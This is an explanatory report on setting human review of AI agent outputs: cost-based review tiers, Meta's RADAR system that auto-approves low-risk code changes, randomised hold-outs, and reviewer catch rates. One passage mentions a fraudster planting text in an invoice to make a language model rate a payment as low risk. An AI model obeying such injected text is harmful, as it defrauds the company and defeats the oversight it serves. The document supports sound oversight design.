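A company can combine these factors into a screening score that estimates how likely each item is to be defective, as Meta does for code changes. These scores can be weak. Xu and colleagues tested theirs on 5,000 coding runs and found that it ranked a run that went wrong above one that didn't about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A score this weak can help reviewers order a queue of minor items, but it is a poor reason to leave a dangerous item unreviewed.

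### Keeping costs out of the probability estimate

Companies increasingly ask a language model to estimate the chance that an output is wrong. If they also tell the model how serious a mistake would be, this can distort its estimate.

*When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI reviewers on 720 proposed software fixes (patches), one that had passed its tests and one that had failed for each of 360 problems. For the main comparison, the researchers gave each reviewer the same patch and evidence twice, telling it once that accepting a bad patch was as serious as rejecting a good one, and once that it was ten times as serious.

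If p is the chance that a patch is bad, accepting it now has an expected loss of 10p, and rejecting it has an expected loss of 1 − p. The reviewer should therefore lower the threshold for rejecting a patch from p = 50% to p = 1/11, or about 9.1%. The estimate of p should stay the same, because the patch hasn't changed.

The estimates changed by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Much of this was ordinary variation, since the reviewers also gave different answers when they got the same prompt twice. The table shows the change that remained after the researchers subtracted that variation, and the loss per problem under the 10-to-1 weighting, where rejecting both patches would give a loss of exactly 1.

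| AI reviewer | Average change in estimate | Change beyond normal variation | Loss from the reviewer's own decisions | Loss when code applies the 9.1% rule to the equal-cost estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.8 points | 2.0 points (could be chance) | 2.55 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 13.6 points | 3.8 points | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 16.9 points | 6.8 points | 2.48 | 1.01 |
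| GPT-5.5/Codex | 15.3 points | 4.9 points | 3.74 | 1.08 |

In a smaller controlled comparison, warning reviewers that bad patches would have more serious consequences led three of the four to rate patches as safer, lowering their average failure estimates by about 7 to 10 points. Grok's average barely changed. All four reviewers made decisions that were worse than rejecting every patch.

The researchers changed the stated cost and the 9.1% threshold together, so they can't tell which one caused the shift. Mistral may have partly copied the threshold. It gave exactly 9.1% as its estimate in 37 of one set of 80 cases, but never in the 80 matching cases that left the number out. Half of the patches were also bad by design, which is unlikely in normal work, so the size of the losses may be different at other companies.

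There is a good case for estimating p and L separately, even if the effect is small elsewhere. The break-even rule, p × d × L > c, already includes the loss, so a reviewer who raises p because L is high makes the company count the loss twice. Lowering p for that reason would partly cancel out the high L. A separate estimate of p is also easier to check, because about 5% of the outputs rated at 5% should turn out to be defective. If the loss changes, the company can recalculate the decision without a new estimate of p.

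The company should therefore ask for the probability without mentioning costs, set the loss separately, and have ordinary code apply the rule. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, also gives a security reason for using fixed rules. If a language model assigns the tiers after reading an invoice, a fraudster could put text in the invoice that causes the model to rate the payment as low risk.

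Estimating risk separately from the consequences of mistakes does not make the estimates accurate. Kudum and colleagues built a system that estimated risk without seeing how the two possible mistakes were weighted, then applied the weights in code. It accepted 58% to 68% of patches when the mistakes were weighted equally. When wrongly accepting a patch was weighted 10 times as heavily as the other mistake, it accepted none, because its estimates were not good enough to justify approval.

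### Choosing when to check

With these ratings, a company can put each kind of output into one of four tiers.

**Approval before execution** means the agent proposes an action and software blocks it until a person agrees. This suits payments, deletions and other actions that can do harm as soon as they run. Jarmak points out that an action may still be possible after a reviewer records a rejection, so the software has to prevent the action from running without approval. The reviewer needs to see the proposed action, the reasons for it and its likely effects. If nobody responds in time, the software should pass the request to someone else or keep blocking the action.

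In **review before release**, the agent finishes a draft and a person checks it before anyone relies on it. This suits code, contracts and reports, which do no harm until somebody uses them. The reviewer sees the whole output, and the agent doesn't have to stop for approval at every step.

**Sampling afterwards** means outputs go straight into use and people later check a random share. It suits outputs whose errors do little harm and are easy to correct.

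In the **automated checks only** tier, software tests every output and people do not routinely review any. This tier suits outputs whose faults a program can recognise and would do little harm if missed. The company still needs people to check a sample of these outputs to find out whether the software is missing faults.

Sampling afterwards can't protect against an irreversible action. Let f be the share of items that people sample and r the share of the loss they can still prevent when they find an error. Sampling then averts, on average,

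f × p × d × r × L

per item. If the action is irreversible, r is zero, and so is the loss averted, even if people check every item. They may learn that the agent is unreliable and prevent later losses, but the losses they find have already happened.

A company can often make an action reversible, which may cost less than approving every instance. It can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, hold payments until the night, or keep deleted files for 30 days. If Railway had waited a day before erasing the PocketOS volume, somebody could have cancelled the deletion. A delay helps only if a person or program checks for errors before it ends.

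### How published schemes divide the work

AWS publishes two different schemes. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, part of its reliability guidance, uses three tiers: autonomous, notify and approve. AWS's security guidance sorts mainly by type of operation. Reid and colleagues divide actions between automated policy and human review.

| Type of action | AWS reliability guidance | AWS security guidance | Reid and colleagues |
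|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Agent acts alone if the risk is low | Agent acts alone | Automated policy if the risk is low |
| Low-risk, reversible change | Agent acts alone | One person approves | Automated policy |
| Medium-risk action | Agent acts and an operator is aware of it | Depends on the company's policy | No separate tier |
| Payment, deletion or external message | A person approves if it is high-risk or irreversible | Stricter approval, sometimes by several people | Human review if it is high-impact, irreversible or external |
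| Novel or low-confidence action | No separate rule | Unusual activity can raise the rating | Human review |

The two AWS schemes conflict on small changes. An agent correcting a customer's phone number could proceed under the reliability guidance but would need approval under the security guidance. A company that makes thousands of such corrections would need many reviewers under the stricter scheme, and AWS warns that too many approval requests lead people to approve without thinking.

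To reduce the load on reviewers, AWS suggests letting them approve a narrow pattern of actions once. An agent might then correct phone numbers without asking each time, but still need approval to change bank details. AWS advises companies never to approve every future action of a given type, and to either exclude riskier actions from these standing approvals or reconfirm the approvals for them regularly.

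The notify tier, which tells an operator about an action as it happens, helps only if the operator has time to stop or reverse the action. For an irreversible action, a notification is no better than sampling afterwards.

Reid and colleagues include likelihood more directly, because they send novel and low-confidence actions to a person even if the impact might be modest. The AWS reliability tiers depend only on impact and reversibility. All three schemes rest on judgement. No trial has compared them, and none sets its tiers by the cost of a review. They help identify actions that need a safeguard, but a company still needs the break-even rule to avoid reviewing too much.

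### Eight outputs from one company

The company and all figures in this example are illustrative. An online seller of car parts uses agents for eight kinds of work, and its reviewers catch 80% of errors. The fourth column shows the expected loss one review would avert, p × d × L, assuming the review happens before any harm.

| Output | Chance of error | Loss from an error | Loss averted by a review | Cost of a review | Tier |
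|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction in an internal guide | 1% | $5 | $0.04 | $5 | Automated checks only |
| Summary of competitors' prices for staff | 5% | $20 | $0.80 | $5 | Sampling afterwards |
| Reply to a question about a delivery | 3% | $15 | $0.36 | $2 | Sampling afterwards |
| $30 refund | 4% | $30 | $0.96 | $3 | Sampling afterwards, with a daily limit |
| Monthly sales report for the board | 10% | $5,000 | $400 | $100 | Review before release |
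| Change to the checkout code | 3% | $20,000 | $480 | $60 | Review before release |
| $40,000 payment to a supplier's new bank account | 1% | $40,000 | $320 | $15 | Approval before execution |
| Deletion of old customer records | 0.5% | $500,000 | $2,000 | $50 | Approval before execution |

Under the break-even rule, only the last four outputs are worth reviewing one by one. Timing then determines which of the two tiers of advance review each belongs in. The supplier payment and the checkout code have similar expected losses, but the payment may be impossible to recover once it leaves the bank, while the code has no effect until the company releases it.

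Refunds need a limit because one mistake may affect many of them at once. If the agent misreads the returns policy, it could refund 2,000 orders overnight and cost the company $60,000. If it normally issues about 20 refunds a day, the company could let it pay out up to $1,500 a day and require approval beyond that. Review would then depend on the day's total rather than on each refund, and the limit would cap the loss from a night of mistaken refunds at $1,500.

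Following the published schemes literally would cost more than it saves for the delivery replies. These are external messages, so Reid and colleagues would send them to a person, and the AWS security guidance would require approval. Reviewing all 5,000 replies a month would cost $10,000 and avert $1,800 in losses. Sampling is cheaper, as long as the agent can discuss only deliveries. If it could also promise compensation or give advice on fitting brakes, an error could cost much more, and replies on those subjects would need a higher tier.

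Reviewers miss one error in five, so each deletion still carries an expected loss of $500 after approval. The company should also keep the deleted records for 30 days where the agent can't reach them.

An output's tier depends on how the company uses it. The summary of competitors' prices needs only sampling while staff read it and decide what to do. If another agent later uses the summary to set the company's prices, an error could cost $20,000 instead of $20. A $5 review would then avert an expected $800 in losses, so the summary would need review before release, even though the work of writing it would be the same.

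## How Meta decides which code changes skip human review

At Meta, a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) approves some code changes that no person has read. Meta calls a proposed code change a diff, and engineers "land" a diff when they merge it into the shared code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how RADAR decides which diffs still need a human reviewer.

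Meta built its system for skipping human review because reviewers were falling behind. In one year, significant lines per diff landed by a person rose by 105.9%, and diffs per developer rose by 51%. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase in diffs. If both growth rates apply to the same work, each developer now produces about three times as many lines as a year earlier. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting.

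### From author to landing

RADAR first identifies who or what wrote the diff. Many diffs come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit in many places. A deterministic codemod follows fixed rules, so engineers approve it once, and its diffs skip both the risk score and the AI reviewer. Other codemods use a language model, whose output varies, so RADAR checks each diff. Diffs also come from RACER, an AI agent that follows runbooks, which are prepared instructions for one type of task, such as removing unused code. RACER lands about 3,000 diffs a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

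RADAR does not let a diff skip human review, however safe it looks, if it changes open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law, or code that requires additional reviews. It also excludes human-written diffs that are unfinished, that a reviewer has already turned down, or that touch certain files. For a human-written diff to skip review, its author must have a suitable role or a recent record of code changes, and must belong to an on-call rotation, the group that responds when a service breaks.

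A diff that reaches this stage must have a low enough Diff Risk Score. An AI reviewer then reads the code and classifies each change as safe or risky. Safe changes include formatting, comments, new tests and the removal of dead code, which nothing is supposed to use. The AI reviewer approves the diff only if every change is classified as safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A single sign of risk, such as a logic error or a security hole, sends the diff to a person.

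These categories are not always safe. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (2025) says one risk of removing dead code is that somebody may need it in an emergency. Ordinary use might not reveal that mistake for months. The confidence score is also the model's own rating, and Adams and colleagues do not report how often it is wrong.

RADAR also runs deterministic checks, which always give the same result for the same diff. Adams and colleagues describe these only briefly, but for human-written diffs the checks include the results of automated builds and tests. An approved bot diff then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it. Adams and colleagues don't report how often anyone rejects a diff during this wait, so it is hard to tell how much protection it adds.

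### The Diff Risk Score

The Diff Risk Score ranks diffs by how likely they are to cause a production incident, a fault serious enough to affect a live service. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) describe how they took a language model already trained on Meta's code and trained it further on past diffs, labelled 1 if they had caused an incident and 0 if they had not. The model takes a new diff's title, test plan and changed code as input, and the probability it assigns to label 1 is the score.

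Incidents are so rare that the researchers trained the model on only five harmless diffs for each harmful one. The raw score therefore probably overstates the chance of an incident, but it can still rank diffs by risk, and RADAR uses that ranking. For example, a threshold of P20 admits only the 20% of diffs with the lowest scores.

The researchers tested the model on 181,052 later diffs, which included 305 incidents (0.17%). The 5% of diffs that the model rated riskiest accounted for 26% of the incidents, the top 10% for 42%, and the top half for 88.5%. The bottom half therefore had about one incident per 2,600 diffs, compared with one per 335 in the top half. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, a 2026 study at Prime Video, also found that code changes alone contain useful signs of risk.

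Meta first used the score to relax code freezes, periods such as the holiday shopping week when teams stop landing changes. Meta (2025) reports that during one event in 2024, engineers landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact".

Using the score to skip human review is riskier. Peer review was Meta's normal practice when Abreu and colleagues collected their data, so the model was trained to predict which diffs cause incidents despite review. As with the steering bolt's detection rating in the FMEA, a low score may therefore depend on the check that Meta wants to drop, because reviewers may have caught the faults in similar diffs.

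### Thresholds and track records

The threshold depends on where the diff came from. These are the main defaults.

| Source of the diff | Risk threshold | Does the AI reviewer read each diff? | What the source must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | None | No | Engineers have approved the codemod |
| AI-generated codemod | Safest 20% | Yes | Engineers have approved its configuration |
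| Most RACER runbooks | Safest 20% | Yes | A clean 60-day record |
| RACER runbooks on an approved list | Safest 50% | Yes | A clean 60-day record and an established safety history |
| Person | Safest 5% | Yes | A suitable role and an on-call rotation |

It makes sense that people face the strictest threshold, because a runbook makes one kind of change over and over, so its past diffs are better evidence about its next one than a developer's more varied work is.

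To pass the record test, a runbook must have landed a minimum number of diffs in the previous 60 days, caused no production incidents, and had few reverts (landed diffs that somebody undid) and few rejections by people. One incident makes it fail, much as one defect ends light sampling under Dodge's plan. Meta also limits each runbook to between 10 and 2,000 diffs a day. A denylist permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or target sensitive areas. RADAR also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", to keep agents from changing the test infrastructure unsupervised.

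A clean record is stronger evidence when it covers more diffs, but Adams and colleagues do not give the minimum number required. At the 0.17% incident rate in the earlier data, a runbook with 300 landed diffs would have a 60% chance of a clean record even if it were no safer than average. It would take about 1,800 diffs without an incident to show, with 95% confidence, that the runbook was safer than average. The record also can't be used to predict a new fault, and at the highest cap, 2,000 faulty diffs could land in a day.

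Each organisation within Meta can change the thresholds. One, which Adams and colleagues call OrgA, relaxed its limit for bot diffs so far that it effectively bypasses the risk score and relies on the AI reviewer. But they also say OrgA applies the 50% and 20% limits, so it is unclear how many of RADAR's diffs the score filtered.

### Deferred review and no review

RADAR makes two decisions about a human-written diff. The first, RADAR Verification, lets the author land the diff immediately and have a person review it later. The second, RADAR Approval, applies stricter criteria and can also cancel the later review. The author can still choose to wait for a human reviewer. Bot-written diffs that pass get no later review.

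Deferred review, like sampling afterwards, can't prevent immediate, irreversible harm. Adams and colleagues do not report separate results for diffs with deferred review and diffs with no review, although the risks differ.

A reported 26.31% of diffs recently passed Verification. This is surprisingly high for a process that by default admits only the safest 5%. Some organisations may have loosened the threshold, or the percentage may leave out diffs that failed earlier checks.

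### Results

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs by the time of the paper and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. At its peak, it reviewed 25,000 a day. The diffs it reviewed had one-third the revert rate of other diffs and one-fiftieth the production incident rate. Both differences are much too large to be due to chance.

Experts also examined every incident. The footnote that reports this is badly worded, but it seems to mean that they thought a human reviewer would have caught none of the faults. This is the paper's most direct evidence about what review would have added, but the experts made these judgements after the event, and probably about few cases. If other diffs still caused incidents at the earlier rate of 0.17%, the diffs that RADAR reviewed would have caused only about 18 incidents.

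InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its own maintainers. Its system, GreenLight, is an open-source version of RADAR. RADAR excludes open-source code, so Meta's results are not direct evidence that automatic approval is safe for PyTorch.

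### Why the low rates don't settle the question

RADAR picks safe diffs, so its incident rate would be low even if human review prevented many incidents. Suppose the diffs it approves would cause one incident per 100,000 diffs with human review and two without it, while other diffs cause 100 per 100,000. Skipping review would double the incident rate for RADAR's diffs, but that rate would still be one-fiftieth of the rate for other diffs.

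Selection can make a large difference: in data from Abreu and colleagues, the safest half of the diffs had about one-eighth the incident rate of the riskier half, even when human review was standard. RADAR often selects more narrowly than that, and its AI reviewer favours changes that can hardly cause an incident, such as comments and formatting. Selection could also explain why the gap is smaller for reverts, since the model was trained to predict incidents.

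The rates also use all the diffs RADAR reviewed, including the 203,570 that it didn't land. Some of those may have landed after human review, but others may never have landed and so could not have caused an incident. If none of them landed, the revert rate per landed diff would be about 54% of the rate for other diffs instead of a third, and the incident rate would be about one thirty-first instead of one-fiftieth. This assumes the comparison group contains only landed diffs, which the paper does not make clear.

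Total harm can rise even when incidents per diff really fall. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation into Meta's use of AI. It reports that code changes rose by 220% in a year, while major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose by 40%. Incidents per change therefore fell by about 56%, yet employees spent 70% more time fixing such problems. These figures cover the whole company, and the summary does not link them to RADAR.

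Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not establish cause, because Meta did not assign diffs to RADAR at random. The mix of eligible diffs may also have changed as the system expanded. They note that engineers can fix a fault without recording an incident, revert a change as a precaution, or blame the wrong change when several land close together. They also warn that the results may not carry over to companies with weaker testing or less gradual releases.

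Even so, they conclude that RADAR can relieve reviewers "without compromising production safety". The evidence is too weak for that and supports only the narrower conclusion that RADAR can find a large group of diffs that rarely cause recorded incidents.

Reviewers also learn the code by reading it, a benefit that incident counts don't measure. Adams and colleagues mention a network analysis that found the trade-off favourable so far, but they don't present its results.

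### The threshold change and the time saved

During the rollout, Meta relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues say that this increased approvals without making the code less safe. But they give only the later approval rate, 60.31%, so readers can't tell how much it rose. They also had no comparison group that kept the old threshold, and they acknowledge that other rules or the models may have changed at the same time.

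The safety figures combine diffs from before and after the threshold changed, so they don't show the effect of the change. Meta could learn more by reporting results separately for diffs between the 25th and 50th percentiles, which the old threshold would have excluded.

The paper also claims that RADAR cuts the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", which is impossible, since a 100% cut would bring the time to zero. DX's *what are code reviews even for* interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, a cut of about 70%. If it means human-reviewed diffs take 330% longer, the cut is about 77%. Diffs also spend 35% less time waiting for and undergoing review. Part of these savings may also come from selection, because simple, safe changes probably close faster than others even with a human reviewer.

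### A randomised hold-out

Meta could measure what human review adds by continuing to review a random share of the diffs that RADAR would land without it.

1. Run every diff through RADAR as usual.
2. Randomly choose 5% of the diffs that pass every check, and have a person review them before they land.
3. Hide RADAR's verdict from the reviewers, as with a low-tier sample.
4. Record each defect that the reviewers find and get corrected, and have other engineers grade how serious it was.
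5. Count reverts, incidents and later bug fixes in both groups over the same period, such as 90 days.

The random choice has to come after the checks, so that the diffs in both groups are equally safe on average. The analysis should keep diffs that their authors abandon after review, because stopping bad changes is one benefit of review.

Meta has already run a similar experiment on risky diffs. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues randomly assigned 15,794 diffs from the riskiest 5% to either the usual review process or one that added a reviewer and a warning before landing. Over five weeks, the new process led to 6% more comments and 13% more abandoned diffs, and raised by nearly 10% the share of diffs whose final version was below the high-risk threshold. It added less than 0.5% to the time diffs took.

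The paper does not report whether incidents fell, and a lower risk score does not prove that they did. But the experiment shows that Meta can assign reviews at random without much delay.

Incidents among RADAR's diffs are probably too rare for a hold-out to measure the effect of human review. The rough estimate of 18 incidents implies a rate of 3.4 per 100,000 diffs without human review. If that rate is right and human review would halve it, a trial with two equal groups would need about 1.4 million diffs in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups together would be more than five times the number of diffs RADAR had reviewed.

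Reverts are a more promising measure. Suppose, for illustration, that RADAR lands 10,000 diffs a day, so a 5% hold-out would send 500 a day to human review. If 1.2% of the unreviewed diffs and 1% of the reviewed ones are later reverted, Meta would need a little over 20,000 reviews for the same chance of detecting the difference, which would take about six weeks.

The defects that reviewers find would be useful sooner. Meta could estimate p × d in the break-even rule, without estimating p and d separately, from the share of held-out diffs in which a reviewer finds a serious defect and gets it corrected. If reviewers found no serious defects in 20,000 diffs, the rule of three would put p × d below 0.015%. At an illustrative $30 per review, reviewing such diffs to catch serious defects would then pay only if each defect cost more than $200,000.

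A review can also protect diffs outside the hold-out. If a reviewer finds a fault in a diff from one runbook, engineers may stop the whole runbook and prevent the same fault in hundreds of unreviewed diffs. A simple comparison of the two groups would then underestimate the value of review. Meta should record every such stop and estimate how many faulty diffs it prevented.

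## Setting review rates for agent outputs

A company that has sorted its agents' outputs by consequence still has to decide how many of each kind its reviewers should read. That depends on how often the agents make mistakes, how many of those mistakes the reviewers catch, and how many hours they have. All three can change from week to week.

### A week of 10,000 outputs

In this illustrative example, a company's agents produce 10,000 outputs in a week, and 3% are defective. A review takes 10 minutes, costs $15 and catches 70% of defects. A defect would cost $20 in each of 8,000 outputs, $600 in each of 1,900, and $100,000 in each of the remaining 100.

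On average, a review averts 0.03 × 0.7 = 2.1% of the possible loss. That is $2,100 for an output that could lose $100,000, $12.60 for one that could lose $600 and 42 cents for one that could lose $20. Each review costs $15, so under the break-even rule people should review all 100 outputs in the $100,000 group and none of the 8,000 in the $20 group. They should also skip the $600 group, where a review costs slightly more than the loss it averts.

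A screening score can split that class by likelihood of defects. Suppose it flags a fifth of the class, or 380 outputs, and 10% of those are defective. The flagged outputs then contain 38 of the class's 57 defects, and the other 1,520 contain 19, a rate of 1.25%. Reviewing a flagged output averts $42 in losses on average, compared with $5.25 for an unflagged one, so the company should review the 380 and skip the rest.

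The score doesn't have to be nearly this good to be worth using. When an error costs $600, review breaks even at a defect rate of about 3.6%, only slightly above the class average of 3%. A random fifth of the class would contain 20% of its defects on average, and reviewing the fifth with the highest risk scores saves money if it contains more than about 24%. If the score were no better than random selection, the company would lose $2.40 on every flagged output it reviewed.

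The company also reviews a random sample of 150 outputs from each of the two groups it would otherwise leave unread.

| Loss from an error (illustrative) | Outputs | Defect rate | Loss averted by a $15 review | Outputs reviewed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 100 | 3% | $2,100 | 100 | 17 |
| $600, flagged | 380 | 10% | $42 | 380 | 63 |
| $600, not flagged | 1,520 | 1.25% | $5.25 | 150 | 25 |
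| $20 | 8,000 | 3% | $0.42 | 150 | 25 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3% | | 780 | 130 |

Reading everything would take 1,667 hours, cost $150,000 and avert about $237,000 in losses. The selective plan would take 130 hours, cost $11,700 (8% as much) and avert about $227,000 in losses (96% as much).

The company pays for the two samples to find out whether the other figures in the table are still accurate. The samples cost $4,500 a week and avert only about $850 in losses, so a manager who judged them by the errors they catch would cancel them.

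About $112,000 of expected loss remains each week, and $90,000 of it comes from errors that reviewers miss in the 100 outputs where errors cost the most. A second reviewer who caught 70% of those missed errors would prevent another $630 of expected loss per output, at a cost of $15 each. This assumes the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error, which may not be true.

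### How a sample reveals a jump in defects

Suppose the company switches its agents to a new model, and the defect rate among the 1,520 unflagged outputs rises from 1.25% to 6%. The agents now make about 72 more errors a week in that group, at a cost of $43,000. The flagged outputs may show no change if the score doesn't detect the new errors.

Reviewers typically found one or two defects in a sample of 150 before the update, and now they find about six. Since reviewers catch 70% of defects, the estimated defect rate is 5.7% (6 ÷ 150 ÷ 0.7), above the break-even rate of 3.6%. Each review in this group would now prevent about $25 in losses, so the company should review the whole group until engineers fix the fault or restore the old model.

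The company needs to choose in advance how many defects should trigger this response. The table shows what happens if it chooses five.

| True defect rate (illustrative) | Average number of defects found in 150 outputs | Chance of finding five or more in one week | Chance of doing so at least once in two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 1.3 | 1% | 2% |
| 3% | 3.2 | 21% | 37% |
| 6% | 6.3 | 76% | 94% |
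| 10% | 10.5 | 98% | Over 99% |

A trigger of five would cause a false alarm about once in two years if nothing changed. After the jump to 6%, it would probably go off in the first week. A lower trigger would catch smaller jumps sooner, but reviewers would have to investigate more false alarms.

Each week's delay in noticing the jump costs $43,000. The company usually knows when it is changing the model, so it can take the full sample of 150 from the first day's outputs instead of spreading it over the week. It would then have about the same chance of noticing the jump on the first day as it would otherwise have over the whole week, before most of the week's errors had happened.

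Testing the new model before the switch is better still. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the company Scale AI for deciding how much human review an agent needs. The paper recommends rerunning the whole evaluation after any material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of cases it handles. If only the cost of review or the estimated skill of the reviewers has changed, a company can recalculate from its existing records.

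If an alarm occurs for the $20 outputs, the company should instead correct the agent or go back to the old model. A jump in the defect rate from 3% to 10% would raise the weekly loss from $4,800 to $16,000, but reviewing all 8,000 outputs would not be worthwhile at any defect rate. Even if every output were wrong, each review would cost $15 and avert only $14. The sample also gives reviewers a chance to notice misclassified outputs.

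### Ranking outputs when hours are short

Many companies have fewer reviewers than the break-even rule requires. They should start with the outputs where an hour of review prevents the most loss, which are not always the ones most likely to be wrong.

In a hypothetical example, an error would cost $2,000 in either a market report or an invoice. The report has a 20% chance of being wrong and takes an hour to check, and its errors are so interconnected that a reviewer corrects only 40% of them. Each invoice has an 8% chance of being wrong and takes 10 minutes to check, and a reviewer corrects 90% of its errors. Reviewing the report prevents an average of $160 in losses. In the same hour, the reviewer could check six invoices and prevent an average of $864 in losses.

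Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, express this idea as a score:

review value = risk × ease of repair × impact ÷ review cost.

Risk is the estimated chance that an answer is wrong (p). Ease of repair is the product of two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how clearly the evidence shows what needs correcting and one for how clear the correction is. If ease of repair is used as the catch rate (d) and impact as the loss in dollars (L), the score is the break-even rule written as a ratio, p × d × L divided by the cost of review. An output is worth reviewing if the ratio is above 1, and a company that is short of hours should review the outputs with the highest ratios first. This order may not be exactly the best one if some reviews take up a large part of the budget, because a long review can leave too little time at the end for another.

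Park and colleagues tested the score on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half were correct, and the researchers had put errors into the other half. They compared a queue ranked by risk alone with one ranked by review value, each with capacity to review 20% of the answers.

| Result at 20% capacity | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers left unreviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
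| Wrong answers left uncorrected | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Unreviewed wrong answers, weighted by impact | 54.9% | 66.8% |

The first row could hardly have differed between the two queues. With 360 wrong answers and only 144 reviews, even a perfect queue would leave 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and both queues consisted almost entirely of wrong answers. But under the researchers' rules, about 43 of the wrong answers in the risk queue were repairable, compared with about 102 in the review-value queue.

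The benchmark's design partly builds in this result. The researchers set the ease-of-repair ratings by hand for each type of error, and the rules for what counted as repaired also depended heavily on the type. Wrong numbers, for example, had the highest rating, and all 60 counted as repairable. When the researchers raised both parts of the rating by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. No human reviewer took part, and the test gave every review the same cost.

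The last row of the table matters more to a company, because the review-value queue favoured easy repairs and left more of the high-impact errors unread. Impact in the benchmark ranged only from 1 to 3, so ease of repair could outweigh it. In the example of 10,000 outputs, losses range from $20 to $100,000, and the outputs with the largest losses would stay at the top of almost any queue.

Park and colleagues also gave no credit for rejecting an answer that the reviewer couldn't repair. But a reviewer who suspects that a $100,000 payment is wrong can block it without knowing the right amount. A company should therefore replace "ease of repair" with the chance that a review prevents the loss, whether by correcting the output or by stopping it.

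The formula is still useful for dividing up scarce hours. Suppose the company in the example has only 60 hours a week, enough for 360 reviews. It would review the 100 most costly outputs first, then the flagged $600 ones. This ranking would leave no time for the random samples, which directly avert little loss, so the company has to set aside time for them. If it cuts each sample to 75 outputs, it has 110 reviews left for the 380 flagged outputs.

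The other 270 flagged outputs then go unread. Another hour of review costs $90 and would avert $252 in losses, so the company is losing money by having too few reviewers. That is a better argument for adding a reviewer than the length of the queue.

### How the results depend on reviewers

The example assumes a 70% catch rate, and Chatrath and colleagues show how much such an assumption can matter. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient's kidneys failed within 48 hours of a scan. Each system answered and stated its confidence. Cases with confidence below a threshold went to a clinician.

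The share of cases that end up right under this arrangement is

share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × review success.

Review success is the chance that a case is right after a clinician has handled it. No clinicians reviewed the cases, so the researchers assumed a success rate of 90%. They set 31 reliability targets for each of the 16 systems, 496 combinations in all, and looked for the threshold that would meet each target with the least review.

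At 90% review success, an average of 53.0% of cases needed review. At 80%, the average rose to 76.3%, and every case went to a clinician in 311 of the 496 combinations.

A simplified calculation shows why the effect is so large. Suppose an agent is right 75% of the time, regardless of which cases go to review, and the company wants 78% of all cases to end up right. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, each review adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a right answer, so the company has to review 20% of cases to gain the 3 points it needs. If reviewers are right 80% of the time, each review adds only 5 points, and the company has to review 60% of cases. If they are right 77% of the time, the company can't reach the target even by reviewing every case.

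When reviewers are less effective, a company with a fixed reliability target buys more of their time. A company that minimises cost buys less, because fewer outputs are then worth reviewing under the break-even rule. Either company should first find out whether better training, clearer evidence or more time per item would make its reviewers more effective.

Assuming that reviewers end up right 80% of the time may not be pessimistic. This success rate differs from the catch rate because it includes cases that the agent already had right. If half of the low-confidence cases are wrong, and reviewers correct 70% of those and spoil none of the others, they end up right on 85%. Their success rate falls as the agent sends them a larger share of wrong cases. Chatrath and colleagues also cite a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two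 working alone.

The quality of the confidence score also affects the workload. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate on the cases used to set the thresholds (72.8% and 72.5%), but to meet a target of 76%, clinicians would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, which left few thresholds to choose from, and all of its cases needed review at this target.

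Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. When they aimed exactly at the target, only 46% of the thresholds passed. When they aimed five points higher, 95% passed. A company that picks a threshold from last month's data should leave a similar margin and test the threshold on outputs that weren't used to choose it.

### Missed rare defects and tired reviewers

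People tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and the usual examples are weapons in airport luggage and tumours on medical scans. Most of the research concerns images, so it is hard to know how large the effect is when people read invoices or code. The effect is still a reason to doubt that reviewers catch the same share of defects in every tier.

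In the example, one in 10 of the flagged $600 outputs is defective, compared with one in 33 of the $100,000 outputs. A reviewer who reads only the $100,000 outputs would go an average of five and a half hours between defects. If the catch rate for that group were 50% instead of 70%, the company would lose an additional $60,000 a week, much more than it gains from reviewing the 380 flagged outputs.

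Putting all 780 outputs in one queue would help a little, because about one in 16 is defective. Reviewers would see defects more often than if they read only the outputs whose failure would do the most harm.

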